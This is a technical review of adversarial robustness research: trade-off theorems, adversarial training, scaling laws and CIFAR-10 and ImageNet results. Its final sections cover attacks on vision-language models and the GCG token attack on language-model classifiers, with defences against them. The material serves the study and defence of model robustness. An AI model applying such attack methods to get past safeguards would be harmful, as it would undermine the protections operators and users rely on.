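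With gradient penalties or Lipschitz bounds, gradient descent can train functions that are much less sensitive to their inputs than the ones it finds by default. Trainable networks therefore don't have to be steep, which makes near-linear units a less serious obstacle to robustness.

If a network is easy to perturb because of superposition, or because it uses dense features that really help to predict the label, a new training method would involve a trade-off. It could make the network more robust by representing fewer features, but the network would lose whatever those features contributed. A wider layer could keep the same features with less overlap, so avoiding superposition might mean using a larger network instead of accepting lower accuracy. Widening the layer would not protect a feature that is weak in the image itself, because an attacker can reverse it in the image before the network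 processes it.

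## What robust learning costs in data, size and accuracy

Different theorems prove that robustness requires at least a certain loss of clean accuracy, or a certain amount of training data, network size or computing time. They therefore concern different meanings of learnability. Each theorem also assumes something about the data, and it applies to photographs only if they satisfy that assumption.

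### One strong feature and many weak ones

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) describes data on which no classifier can be both very accurate and robust. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. One strong feature equals y 95% of the time and −y otherwise. The other d features are weak, each normally distributed with mean ηy and variance 1.

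With d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, the sign of one weak feature gives the right class only 51% of the time. Averaging all 10,000 features reduces the standard deviation from 1 to 0.01. The average then typically lies three standard deviations on the correct side of zero, so its sign is right 99.9% of the time.

An L∞ attacker with a budget of 0.06 can shift every weak feature by 0.06 toward the wrong class. This moves the mean of the weak features' average from 0.03 to −0.03, and the accuracy of a classifier that uses this average falls to 0.1%. The strong feature is +1 or −1, so a change of 0.06 can't reverse its sign. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is right 95% of the time, with or without this attack.

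Every way of combining the features involves a trade-off between clean and robust accuracy. The attack gives the weak features of class +1 exactly the distribution that those of class −1 have on ordinary data. Suppose an input has a strong feature of +1 and weak features that look like class −1. On ordinary data, it almost certainly belongs to class −1 and is one of the 5% of cases in which the strong feature is wrong. Under attack, an identical input can come from class +1, in the 95% of cases in which the strong feature is right. Labeling such inputs +1 raises robust accuracy by 0.95 for every 0.05 it lowers clean accuracy.

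Robust accuracy is at most p/(1 − p) times the clean error rate, where p is the reliability of the strong feature. When p is 0.95, this factor is 19, so a classifier with 99% clean accuracy has at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% has at most 76%.

This limit holds for any classifier and any amount of data, but it depends on how far the attacker can shift each feature. If the shift is at most 0.01, the average of the weak features is still right 97.7% of the time, which beats the strong feature. The conflict also disappears if the strong feature is always right. Training can still find the robust solution, though that solution is less accurate. If the weak features are slightly stronger (η of at least 0.04 here), minimizing the loss under attack leads a linear classifier to the robust solution with 95% accuracy, as Tsipras and colleagues also proved.

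### Distances between real classes

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, argued that real images don't force a choice between accuracy and robustness. They measured the L∞ distance from each image to the nearest training image with a different label. The table gives the smallest distances they found, excluding a few duplicated or very noisy images. SVHN is a dataset of house-number photographs.

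| Dataset | From test to training images | Between training images | Perturbation budget |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.224 | 0.180 | 0.005 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.220 | 0.212 | 0.031 |
| SVHN | 0.110 | 0.094 | 0.031 |
| MNIST | 0.812 | 0.737 | 0.1 |

If every possible image of one class is at least 2r from every possible image of another, an image perturbed by less than r is still closer to its own class than to any other. A classifier that gives each input the class of the nearest possible image therefore makes no mistakes, even on images perturbed by less than r. If the CIFAR-10 measurements held for all possible images, r would be 0.106, or 27/255, more than three times the usual limit on perturbation size.

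This rule, however, requires knowing every image that each class could contain. A training set contains only some of them, and a new picture of a dog may be closer to a cat in the training set than to any of the dogs. The theorem establishes that a robust classifier exists for separated classes, but not that anyone can learn it from 50,000 examples.

Yang and colleagues replied that the classes in Tsipras and colleagues' model are not separated, since normally distributed features can take any value. But a finite sample from that model would pass the distance test. The difference between two inputs from opposite classes has a standard deviation of about 1.4 in each weak feature, so among 10,000 features, some will almost always differ by more than 4. Even in a sample of 50,000 inputs, the closest pair from opposite classes would be about 4.4 apart, more than 70 times the 0.06 that the attacker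 can change any feature by. Distances between sampled images therefore can't establish that an accurate and robust classifier exists.

Human vision is better evidence, because people recognize these images and perturbations within the budget don't change their answers. Tsipras and colleagues accept that people are robust but point out that networks are more accurate than people on some benchmarks, possibly because the networks use fragile features that people ignore. If so, a network restricted to what people can see might lose a few points of accuracy, though nobody has measured how many.

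### A trade-off that more data could remove

Robust training can also reduce clean accuracy when a perfect robust classifier exists and the network can represent it. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues, 2020) proved this for linear regression, which predicts a number from a weighted sum of inputs.

For example, suppose the true rule is y = x₁ + x₃, and the training set contains only the input (0, 0, 1), whose correct output is 1. Many weights fit this example, and the usual choice is the smallest, (0, 0, 1). If we add a second input, (1, 1, 0), whose correct output is also 1, the smallest weights that fit both examples are (0.5, 0.5, 1), whereas the true weights are (1, 0, 1).

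The second example has made the first weight more accurate but the second less accurate. If x₁ has variance 1 and x₂ has variance 10 in new data, the average squared error rises from 1 to 0.25 × 1 + 0.25 × 10 = 2.75. Adversarial training also adds correctly labelled examples, which can raise the error in the same way. This increase disappears when there are enough examples to determine all the weights.

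Raghunathan and colleagues proposed robust self-training to fix this loss of accuracy. They first train an ordinary model and use it to label a large set of unlabelled inputs. They then train a robust model on the original data and the newly labelled inputs, which keeps its predictions close to the ordinary model's on typical inputs. For linear regression without noise, and with unlimited unlabelled data, they proved that the robust model's error on ordinary inputs is never larger than the ordinary model's, and that attacks don't increase the robust model's error.

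On CIFAR-10, adding 500,000 unlabelled images raised the clean accuracy of an adversarially trained network from 87.3% to 91.8%. An ordinary network reached 95.2% without the extra images and 96.4% with them, so the gap narrowed from 7.9 to 4.6 points. The extra images have to be new, since *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2019) reports that robust training gained almost nothing from altered copies of the existing training images (data augmentation).

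Experiments on training set size seem to conflict. Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training improved clean accuracy when there were few training images, most clearly on MNIST, and reduced it when there were many. Raghunathan and colleagues found on CIFAR-10 that the drop in clean accuracy shrank as the training set grew, and suggested that it would disappear with unlimited data.

Both patterns could be parts of a single curve. According to Raghunathan and colleagues, Min and colleagues (2020) proved for a simple model that, as data is added, the loss first grows and then shrinks to zero if the perturbations are small, but persists even with unlimited data if they are large enough to change the true answer. Min and colleagues tested this only on simulated data. The CIFAR-10 results show that part of the loss comes from limited data, but it is a guess that more data would eliminate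 all of it.

### How many more examples robustness needs

*Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) examines how many training examples robustness needs when one is enough for clean accuracy. In the paper's data, each of d features has a mean for class +1 and the opposite mean for class −1, plus independent normal noise. A typical mean has size 1, and the standard deviation of the noise grows as the fourth root of d.

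With 10,000 features, means of ±1 and a standard deviation of 5, a learner can use a single example from class +1 as the weights of a linear classifier. New inputs from that class then score 10,000 on average, with a standard deviation of about 2,600, so clean accuracy is above 99.9%.

But most of each weight is noise. The weights have an average size of 4.1, so an L∞ attacker with a budget of 0.25 can lower the score by 0.25 × 4.1 × 10,000, or about 10,200, which brings accuracy below one half. Averaging three examples cancels some of the noise in the weights and reduces their average size to 2.4. The same attack then lowers the score by only 6,100, and the classifier is right about 99% of the time.

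Needing three examples instead of one is a modest increase, but Schmidt and colleagues proved that the number needed grows with the dimension d, roughly as ε²√d. For the same ε, going from the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image to the 150,528 values of an ImageNet image would multiply that number by seven.

They also proved that no learning method can do much better. With fewer than a constant times ε²√d / log d examples, the expected robust accuracy is at most about one half, regardless of the network or computing time. With so few examples, even the best estimates of the class means are small. The attacker computes the same estimates and shifts each new input by that amount toward the other class. After this shift, the training examples no longer help the learner tell the classes apart.

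The theorem rules out robust learning from a small sample of such data, but this limit does not hold for all data. Schmidt and colleagues also studied features that are either +1 or −1 and match the class slightly more often than not. A linear classifier again needs many more examples to be robust. But a classifier that first rounds each feature to the nearer of +1 and −1 removes every perturbation smaller than 1, so a single example is enough for 99% accuracy, even under attack.

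On MNIST, where images are nearly black and white, a rounding layer of this kind greatly reduced the number of images needed for robust training. It made no significant difference on CIFAR-10. An adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network resisted attacks on almost all of its training images but only 47% of test images, which is consistent with a shortage of training data.

Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn (2018), in *Adversarial examples from computational constraints*, proved that if a known list of classifiers includes a robust one for the task, the number of examples needed to find a nearly equally robust one grows only with the logarithm of the list's length. Their method tests every classifier on the list against the examples, which can take an impractically long time. For the first kind of data that Schmidt and colleagues studied, the number of examples the method needs is proportional to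 d.

The guarantee is useless when the list is too long. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) constructs such a case. Each input is a corner of a hypercube, labeled by an arbitrary rule, plus an extra coordinate with the same sign as the label. A linear classifier that uses only this extra coordinate is always right. If an attacker can reverse the coordinate, the learner has to know the arbitrary rule, and the labels of some corners give no information about the rest. With 30 coordinates, there are more than a billion corners. A perfectly robust classifier exists for every such rule, but finding it requires seeing most of the possible inputs. Photographs are surely more regular than this, since networks sometimes classify new images correctly under attack.

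### A minimum size for smooth networks

Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, related a network's size to how smooth it can be. Suppose a network with p parameters fits n training examples of dimension d. If the labels contain some noise and the network fits them more closely than the noise should allow, then its Lipschitz constant L is at least about

L ≥ √(nd / p)

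up to constants and logarithmic factors. The inputs here have a typical length of about 1 and the labels lie between −1 and +1.

A network needs roughly n parameters to fit n training examples with d values each, and roughly nd to fit them smoothly. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images with 3,072 values each, so nd is about 154 million. Leaving out the constants, a network with 50,000 parameters would have a Lipschitz constant of at least 55. The minimum falls to 10 with 1.5 million parameters and to 1 with 154 million.

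The proof is a counting argument that assumes isoperimetry, meaning that any function with a small Lipschitz constant takes nearly the same value on almost all inputs. Many high-dimensional distributions have this property, including the normal distribution. For d-dimensional inputs, a fixed function with Lipschitz constant L has a chance of at most about exp(−nd/L²) of matching n noisy labels. A network with p parameters can represent roughly exp(p) noticeably different functions, so one of them is likely to fit only if p is at least about nd/L².

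This minimum can't be raised much, because about nd parameters are also enough. With that many parameters, a network can store every training input and respond only near those inputs, as in the earlier example where each input had its own hidden unit.

The law doesn't apply to a network that doesn't fit the noise, for example because training was stopped early. The law also assumes isoperimetry. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) drops this assumption and obtains a weaker bound of order √(n/p), without the factor d. For general data, this bound doesn't rule out a smooth fit to 50,000 images with about 50,000 parameters.

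Bubeck and Sellke compared the law with real networks but called the comparison highly speculative. In the experiments of Mądry and colleagues on MNIST, robust accuracy jumped from about 10% to 90% at around 200,000 parameters and kept rising as the networks grew to 3 million. If d is the number of directions in which digits really vary, somewhere between 15 and 150, the law predicts that one to ten million parameters are needed.

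For ImageNet, they estimated that a robust model would need 10 to 100 billion parameters, far more than any robust network had at the time, and suggested that robust ImageNet models might be too small. This estimate assumes that images vary in about 2,000 directions. They also cited a published estimate of about 40 directions, which would give 560 million parameters for their count of 14 million images. Robustly trained networks had already reached that size, so we can't tell from the law whether today's networks are large enough.

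The law is also limited because L is the function's steepest slope anywhere, which may occur far from any real image. Bubeck and Sellke note that a function can fit the data with an extremely small average squared gradient.

von Berg, Fono and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Robustness*, close much of this gap by working with distances between inputs. They measure the average distance from an input to the nearest one with a different predicted label, which, unlike L, doesn't change when the logits are rescaled. For classifiers that fit noisy data too closely, they prove that this distance is at most of order √(p/(nd)). With CIFAR-10's dimensions and no constants, that is 0.1 for 1.5 million parameters and 1 for 154 million. A network that is too small therefore has to be fragile on typical inputs, and not only in some remote place.

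The proof still assumes isoperimetry and that no available classifier is perfect, for instance because of label noise. It covers only a finite set of classifiers, but von Berg and colleagues extend it to continuous weights with a different measure of robustness. In their experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10, wider networks did have larger distances. But the theorem sets only a minimum size, so a network can have 154 million parameters and still be fragile, as most large networks are.

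### Robust classifiers that are too hard to find

Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn listed four possible reasons why known classifiers are vulnerable: no robust classifier exists, finding one takes too much data, finding one takes too much computation, or researchers haven't yet found the right algorithm. They constructed a task for which the third reason, computation, is correct.

Suppose two classes each draw a single number from a different distribution. In class A, the number is +1 or −1 with equal probability. In class B, it is 0 with probability 2/3, and +√3 or −√3 with probability 1/6 each. Both distributions have mean 0, variance 1 and the same average cube. But every value in A is at least 0.73 away from every value in B, so someone who sees the number can still tell the classes apart after a small perturbation.

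The full construction uses distributions that agree on many more such averages and hides them in a few directions of a high-dimensional space. The other directions contain only normally distributed noise. A learner that knows the directions can classify robustly. Without that knowledge, it has to find them, and almost every average it computes looks the same for the two classes.

The difficulty theorem covers methods that learn from statistical queries, which are approximate averages over the data. These include stochastic gradient descent and most other common methods. The number of queries they need grows exponentially with a power of the dimension, although a number of examples proportional to the dimension contains enough information.

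This task is hard even without an attacker, so Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn added one coordinate, which is 0 for one class and a small number ρ for the other. A linear classifier can then learn the task easily. But an attacker whose budget exceeds ρ can erase the extra coordinate, so learning a robust classifier is still as hard as before.

*Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators* (Bubeck, Lee and colleagues, 2018) extends the earlier result to every efficient algorithm, under a standard cryptographic assumption. In its task, one class consists of random bits and the other of bits from a generator with a secret key. Anyone with the key can tell the classes apart, even after changes comparable in size to the inputs. Without the key, no efficient algorithm can learn to do much better than guessing. As before, adding a coordinate to the inputs makes the task easy when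 there is no attacker.

Computational difficulty can also protect the defender. *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness* (2019) describes a task and a classifier for which adversarial examples exist close to the classifier's inputs, but attackers with limited computing power rarely find them.

Nobody has proved that natural images are hard in this way, and Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn call this the most important open question for their thesis. In the hard tasks, an efficient learner's classifier does little better than guessing under attack. Adversarially trained networks do much better than guessing on photographs, so photographs can't be as hard as these tasks at the usual budgets. A milder computational barrier might still limit robust accuracy.

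### Strict limits for some data, but not for all

Some of these limits are strict. On the data of Tsipras and colleagues, no method can combine 99% clean accuracy with more than 19% robust accuracy at that budget. Katzir and Elovici's conclusion is meant to hold for any data, but it fails for the features of +1 and −1 that Schmidt and colleagues studied, where robustness requires only an added rounding step.

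The theorems make it plausible that a robust classifier of photographs must lose some accuracy, but they don't establish how much. Simple models can also mislead by understating the loss. In *Unique properties of adversarially trained linear classifiers on Gaussian data*, Hayes (2020) trained a linear classifier on a single normally distributed feature with means of +1 and −1. He let the attacker shift every training input by 20, so that each one looked like an extreme example of the wrong class. The classifier still reached 84.06% clean accuracy, when the best possible was 84.13%. However, a network trained on CIFAR-10 did not tolerate perturbations that made its training images look mislabelled. Experiments on images are therefore needed to measure how much accuracy a robust image classifier has to lose.

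## How much robustness adversarial training achieves

Adversarial training uses the input gradient to attack the current network and the weight gradient to train it on the altered images, so it is the most direct test of whether a network that is harder to fool is also harder to train. The best networks trained this way still misclassify about a quarter of CIFAR-10 test images under attack, but they classify ordinary images almost as well as comparable networks trained without it.

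### One step of adversarial training

Mądry and colleagues described adversarial training as a minimisation with a maximisation inside it:

min over θ of E[ max over δ of J(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here θ stands for the weights, E is the average over labelled images, and δ is any perturbation within the budget. For each image, the attacker picks the perturbation that raises the loss most. The trainer picks the weights that minimize the average of this worst-case loss.

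Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a deep network, so projected gradient descent stands in for it. One training step goes as follows:

1. Take a batch of labelled images and add a random perturbation within the budget to each.
2. Hold the weights fixed and run several steps of projected gradient descent on each image, using the input gradient to raise the loss.
3. Hold the perturbed images fixed and compute the weight gradient for the correct labels. Take an ordinary step of gradient descent.

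For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used seven attack steps of 2/255 and a budget of 8/255.

The last stage holds the worst perturbation, δ, fixed, even though it changes with the weights. Danskin's theorem justifies this. At an exact maximum, a tiny change in δ has no first-order effect on the loss, so the worst-case loss changes with the weights at the same rate as if δ were fixed. The theorem requires a smooth loss and an exact maximum. ReLU networks attacked by projected gradient descent meet neither condition, but the loss under attack still fell steadily in the experiments.

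The two digit classifiers from the discussion of retraining both give "3" a lead of 2 on the same image, but one has weight differences of 0.05 at all 784 pixels and the other has them at only 40. The ordinary loss is 0.13 for both, so ordinary training favours neither. With ε = 0.25, an attacker can cut the lead by 9.8 in the first classifier and by 0.5 in the second. This raises the losses to 7.8 and 0.20, so adversarial training strongly favours the second.

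The attack also strengthens the learning signal. It raises the size of each entry of the error signal from 0.12 on the unperturbed image to 0.9996 on the first classifier's perturbed image, because the network now misclassifies the image with high confidence.

### The first robust networks

On MNIST, the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues had a clean accuracy of 98.8%, compared with 99.2% after ordinary training. When each pixel could be changed by up to 0.3, their strongest attack reduced its accuracy to 89.3%, a targeted attack of 40 steps to 92.7%, and an untargeted attack of the same length to 93.2%. Katzir and Elovici's argument is about targeted attacks, but two years before they published it, gradient descent had already produced a network that withstood most such attacks.

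CIFAR-10 was harder. The robust network reached 87.3% clean accuracy, compared with 95.2% for the same design with ordinary training. Under a 20-step attack at 8/255, the robust network correctly classified 45.8% of test images.

In one experiment, adversarial training prevented small networks from learning. Mądry and colleagues started with an MNIST network whose convolutional layers had two and four filters, and kept doubling its size. When they trained the small networks against projected gradient descent, the networks gave every image the same label, although ordinary training could have made them accurate. Larger networks of the same design learned well from the same data and attack.

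The collapse makes sense as a way to minimise the loss. A network that gives each of ten classes a probability of 10%, whatever the image, has a loss of log 10, or about 2.3, and no attack can raise it. If a small network can't get its worst-case loss below 2.3 by using the image, it does better with this constant output. Gradient descent still had a signal to follow in these runs, but the network was too small to represent a better solution.

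### CIFAR-10 from 2017 to 2026

Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose quickly until 2024. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) reports the current record. The table shows robust accuracy over time for perturbations of up to 8/255. The 2017 figure comes from projected gradient descent, which is a weaker test than AutoAttack or the similarly strong evaluations used for the other figures, so the true rise since 2017 is probably a little larger than the table shows.

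| Year | Network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2017 | Wide ResNet of Mądry and colleagues | 87.3% | 45.8% |
| 2019 | Network trained with extra unlabelled images | – | 59.53% |
| 2020 | WideResNet-70-16 | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| 2023 | WideResNet-70-16 | – | 70.69% |
| 2024 | WideResNet-94-16 | 93.68% | 73.71% |

The figures for 2019 and 2020 come from RobustBench and an early copy of its leaderboard. A WideResNet-70-16 has 70 layers, each 16 times the standard width.

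Clean accuracy rose along with robust accuracy, and the most robust network in the table is also the most accurate. This suggests that resistance to steering doesn't always come at the expense of learning. But the later networks also had far more resources. The 2024 network trained on 300 million synthetic images from diffusion models, mixed with real CIFAR-10 images, and its training took more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations. According to Bartoldson and colleagues, an adversarial training step with ten attack steps takes nine times as much computation as an ordinary training step.

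Without those resources, the basic method has hardly improved. Gonçalves, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation*, trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 alone and got 85.04% clean accuracy and 44.28% under AutoAttack. When they added their own component for rescaling the network's activations, accuracy under AutoAttack rose to 47.28% and clean accuracy fell to 84.37%. Most of the progress since 2017 therefore seems to come from more data, larger networks and more computing time.

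The record has stood for two years. Bartoldson and colleagues' network was still first on RobustBench in April 2026, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) reports the same rank for June. None of the 98 CIFAR-10 models that *VanillaBench* counted at this budget is newer than 2024.

MeanSparse adds an operation to the record network after training, which appeared to improve its robust accuracy to 75.28% under AutoAttack. A stronger attack used a substitute gradient in the backward pass, as Athalye and colleagues had done against masked gradients. It reduced the accuracy to 73.10%, slightly below the original network's 73.71%.

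### ImageNet and the cost in clean accuracy

*VanillaBench* compares each robust model with an ordinary network of the same design, or of a similar design where no exact match exists. The averages are:

| Benchmark | Models | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Clean accuracy lost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | 20 | 91.79% | 76.36% | 3.5 points |
| CIFAR-10, L∞ 8/255 | 98 | 87.49% | 53.44% | 7.6 points |
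| ImageNet, L∞ 4/255 | 30 | 73.12% | 46.69% | 8.5 points |
| CIFAR-100, L∞ 8/255 | 38 | 66.61% | 32.12% | 17.5 points |

The loss is largest on CIFAR-100, which has ten times as many classes as CIFAR-10 and a tenth as many training images per class. With exact matches only, the loss falls to 14.0 points. The best CIFAR-100 network on RobustBench, from 2023, reaches 75.22% clean and 42.66% robust accuracy.

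The averages include many old and small models. The ten most robust ImageNet models have an average clean accuracy of 77.94%, and the adversarially trained Swin Transformer described earlier had 56.12% robust accuracy at 4/255. One robust ImageNet model was even 0.39 points more accurate than its ordinary counterpart. But *VanillaBench* took many of its ImageNet baselines from an older training recipe, so adversarial training may still have reduced that model's accuracy.

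The size of the accuracy gap depends heavily on the baseline. On CIFAR-10, the record network's accuracy of 93.68% is 2.3 points below that of an ordinary WideResNet-28-10 and 5.8 points below the 99.5% of the best ordinary model of any design. Neither comparison isolates the effect of adversarial training, because the record network was trained with synthetic images and the others had different designs or training data. But against any plausible baseline, the gap is too small to count as a failure to learn.

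### Scaling laws and a predicted ceiling

Bartoldson and colleagues wanted to know how much further data and size could take this method. They trained eight WideResNets, with 6 million to 316 million weights, on up to 100 million synthetic images each. They then fitted the loss under attack with a formula borrowed from research on language models:

L = A / N^α + B / D^β + E

N is the number of weights and D the number of training images seen. The first term shrinks as the network grows, and the second as the data grows. E is what remains when N and D are unlimited. The other letters are fitted constants.

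They let B and E depend on the quality of the synthetic images, measured by the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), a statistical distance between generated and real images. Their seven generators had FIDs from 35.54 down to 1.65, where 0 is a perfect match. The fitted formula also predicted the losses for two generators they had left out of the fit.

For a fixed amount of computing, the formula gives the best split between model size (N) and the amount of training data (D). With high-quality images, the best N grows as the 0.48 power of the computing budget and the best D as the 0.52 power. With 100 times the budget, the best split therefore uses about nine times as many weights and eleven times as many images.

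By this rule, the 2023 record network was too large for the amount of computing used to train it. Bartoldson and colleagues used the same amount to train a network with 79 million weights instead of 267 million, and it reached 71.59% robust accuracy, about a percentage point more. A network trained entirely on synthetic images reached 71.7%.

The same formula implies that further scaling will soon bring little improvement. With perfect synthetic images, the minimum loss, E, is 0.48, which the paper converts to a robust accuracy of roughly 90%. At 10²⁵ operations, thousands of times the compute used for the record network, the predicted loss is still 0.53. The paper estimates that matching human performance would take about 10³⁰ operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 graphics processors of the time.

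These predictions extrapolate far beyond the data. The largest is for about a billion times the computing that the record network needed. All the data come from one family of networks, one training method and one dataset. Another version of the formula put E at 0.52. The ceiling is best understood as a limit on this way of training, and a more efficient method might avoid it. Still, the slow gains predicted near the ceiling fit the lack of a new record since 2024.

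### When the attack changes the picture

Part of the ceiling may come from the test. Under AutoAttack, the record network misclassified 2,629 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, including those it got wrong without an attack. Three members of the research team and the language model GPT-4 classified the attacked versions of these images. The three people then classified the originals, and their accuracy was about 25% lower on the attacked versions.

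If the people had been right on every image that the network got right, they would have averaged 90.46% accuracy over the whole test set. Under the same assumption, GPT-4's accuracy would have been 85.31%.

Bartoldson and colleagues classed 727 of the attacked images as invalid, meaning they no longer clearly showed the labelled object. An image counted as valid if at least two of the four classifiers classified it correctly, or if one person did so with high confidence. For 39% of the invalid images, most of the people chose the same wrong class as the network.

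The 8/255 budget assumes that an attack leaves the true label unchanged, but this seems to be false for about 7% of the test set when the attack targets a highly robust network. Faint patterns can fool an ordinary network, whereas an attack on a robust one often has to change what the picture shows. A better classifier therefore could not correct some of the robust network's remaining errors.

The human figure of 90.46% is suggestively close to the predicted ceiling, but this could be a coincidence. The figure could not have been below 73.71%, because it counts every image that the network classified correctly as correct for people too. Three colleagues are also a small sample, and nobody designed the perturbations to fool them specifically, so their accuracy under a direct attack might be lower.

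Even with the invalid images removed, the network is far less accurate than people. It was right on 79.49% of the remaining 9,273 images, compared with an estimated 96.46% for people.

### Training for too long

Ordinary networks usually keep doing well on new images even when they train long after fitting their training set, but adversarially trained networks often don't. *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (Rice, Wong and Kolter, 2020) found that fitting the training set too closely greatly reduced robust accuracy on test images. This robust overfitting appeared on SVHN, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, and under both L∞ and L2 budgets.

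The simplest remedy was to stop training early, when robust accuracy on held-out images was highest. Rice and colleagues also tried data augmentation and several kinds of regularisation, which penalise complicated solutions. None of these methods, used alone, did significantly better than stopping early.

Gradient descent easily reduces the training loss here, but the model's fit to the attacked training images doesn't carry over to new ones. This agrees with the theorem of Schmidt and colleagues that robustness can need far more examples than clean accuracy.

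In theory, fitting the training set closely isn't always harmful. In *Can overfitted deep neural networks in adversarial training generalize?*, Shi, Liu and colleagues (2024) proved that a large enough network can have almost no error on attacked training data and still do well on attacked new data. This holds when the data are of good quality, the classes are well separated and the perturbations are not too large. The proof shows that such networks exist, but it doesn't show that gradient descent will find them.

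A very large supply of synthetic images reduces overfitting in practice. In most of their scaling-law runs, Bartoldson and colleagues showed the network each image only once, which left little opportunity to memorise. Networks trained on poor-quality synthetic images began to overfit sooner.

### Collapse under a one-step attack

Most of the computation in adversarial training goes to the repeated attack, so an obvious way to reduce it is to use a single step. Mądry and colleagues tried this with the fast gradient sign method. When they allowed large perturbations, the network learned to handle only the few that this method produces. It had no robustness to projected gradient descent and also did badly on ordinary images.

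Wong, Rice and Kolter reported in 2020 that training with a one-step attack works much better if the attack starts from a random point within the budget. They also described a failure now called catastrophic overfitting. Training appears to go well, and then the network's accuracy under a multi-step attack suddenly falls almost to zero, while its accuracy under the one-step attack stays high.

A network can defeat a one-step attack by making its loss curve sharply around an image. Suppose that along the attack direction the loss is 0.1 at the original image, rises to 3 at a distance of 4/255, and falls back to 0.1 at 8/255. A single step of 8/255 jumps over the peak, so training uses the loss of 0.1 and does almost nothing to correct the high loss at 4/255. An attack that took smaller steps would stop near the peak. The network learns this form of gradient masking without anyone designing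 it, because it lowers the training loss.

*Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) compares one-step and ten-step training for a small network, a PreActResNet-18. The figures are robust accuracies under AutoAttack:

| Perturbation size | CIFAR-10, ten steps | CIFAR-100, ten steps | CIFAR-100, one step with noise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
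| 8/255 | 46.95% | 23.78% | 22.68% |
| 12/255 | 33.30% | 15.61% | 14.57% |
| 16/255 | 22.29% | 10.93% | 10.30% |
| 32/255 | 11.48% | 4.13% | 0.00% |

The method that takes less compute is nearly as good up to 16/255 and then fails completely. Adding a penalty designed to prevent this collapse brought the last figure back up to 3.46%, so the failure comes from the training attack and can largely be fixed.

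The CIFAR-10 column shows a different limit. Accuracy at 32/255 is 11.48%, barely above the 10% that a network would get under any attack by giving every image the same label. A perturbation of this size can move an image more than half the smallest distance that Yang and colleagues measured between CIFAR-10 classes. A classifier that had to resist perturbations of any size would have nothing left to learn, but perturbations of unlimited size can also change the content of the picture.

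### Teaching a robust network something new

Katzir and Elovici based their argument on a network that has to learn new labels after training. Transfer learning is a practical version of this test. A network trained on one dataset continues training on another, usually with its last layer replaced. If resistance to attack came from a loss of learnability, robust networks should adapt badly.

Salman and colleagues tried this in 2020 with networks trained on ImageNet. The adversarially trained networks were less accurate than ordinary ones on ImageNet, but often more accurate after both were fine-tuned on other image datasets. This is strong evidence against the claim, because accuracy after fine-tuning measures how well a network can learn once it has become robust. The result also fits the idea that adversarial training removes fragile features that help on one dataset but matter less on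 others.

More recent work reuses robust networks inside larger systems. In *Get Rich or Die Scaling*, McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025) compared three versions of LLaVA, a model that answers questions about pictures. LLaVA consists of an image encoder, which turns the picture into a list of features, and a language model, which takes those features as input.

The original LLaVA had no adversarial training. FARE-LLaVA uses an encoder adversarially fine-tuned on ImageNet with a budget of 2/255. For Delta2-LLaVA, researchers adversarially trained the encoder on web-scale image and caption data, then trained the full model to follow instructions about attacked images, with a budget of 8/255. Averaged over four benchmarks, the original LLaVA scored 1.0 under attack, FARE-LLaVA scored 20.1 and Delta2-LLaVA scored 61.5.

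Delta2-LLaVA evidently learned a complicated new task on top of robust features. These scores all come from attacked images, so they don't measure how much accuracy the model lost on ordinary ones. The models also differ in how much training they had, so the encoder's robustness may not explain the whole improvement.

McDonald and colleagues also fine-tuned the image encoder of a reasoning model, InternVL 3.5 gpt-oss 20B. Longer reasoning had done little to protect the model from attacked images, but after the fine-tuning it made the model significantly more robust, so the rest of the system could still use the altered encoder.

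### Adversarial training of text classifiers

Images are convenient for testing because pixel values vary almost continuously. Text is made of separate tokens (words or word fragments), so an attacker has to replace or add whole tokens. GCG, a widely used attack on language models, uses the input gradient to choose promising tokens and then tests them.

Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, measured how the resources needed to resist GCG grow with model size. He registered his method before looking at any results, then reanalysed public data from Howe and colleagues, who had turned Pythia language models of eight sizes, from 7.6 million to 2.6 billion weights, into classifiers. The main task was to recognise spam.

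Each model first learned the task through ordinary training. In each round of adversarial training, Howe and colleagues attacked 200 training examples and then trained the model on 1,000 examples, some clean and some attacked. Canale counted the compute used, including the search for attacks, until GCG succeeded on at most 10% of its attempts in two consecutive tests. Clean accuracy also had to stay within two points of its starting value.

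All 16 runs, two for each model size, met the target. The compute needed for the defence grew as model size to the power 0.60 (95% interval 0.42 to 0.78), so a model ten times as large needed about four times as much. Pretraining compute grew in proportion to model size, so the defence fell from about 0.3% of pretraining compute for the smallest model to 0.03% for the largest. Larger models needed fewer examples, though each example took more compute to process.

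At every size tested, these classifiers could become much harder to attack without losing accuracy. The exponent is less certain. Howe and colleagues gave the smallest model 60 rounds and the largest only 5, and strengthened the attacks more slowly for the small models. This may have overstated the training compute that small models needed and made the exponent too low. For the four smallest sizes, which shared a schedule, the estimate was 0.25, but the interval ran from −0.37 to 0.87.

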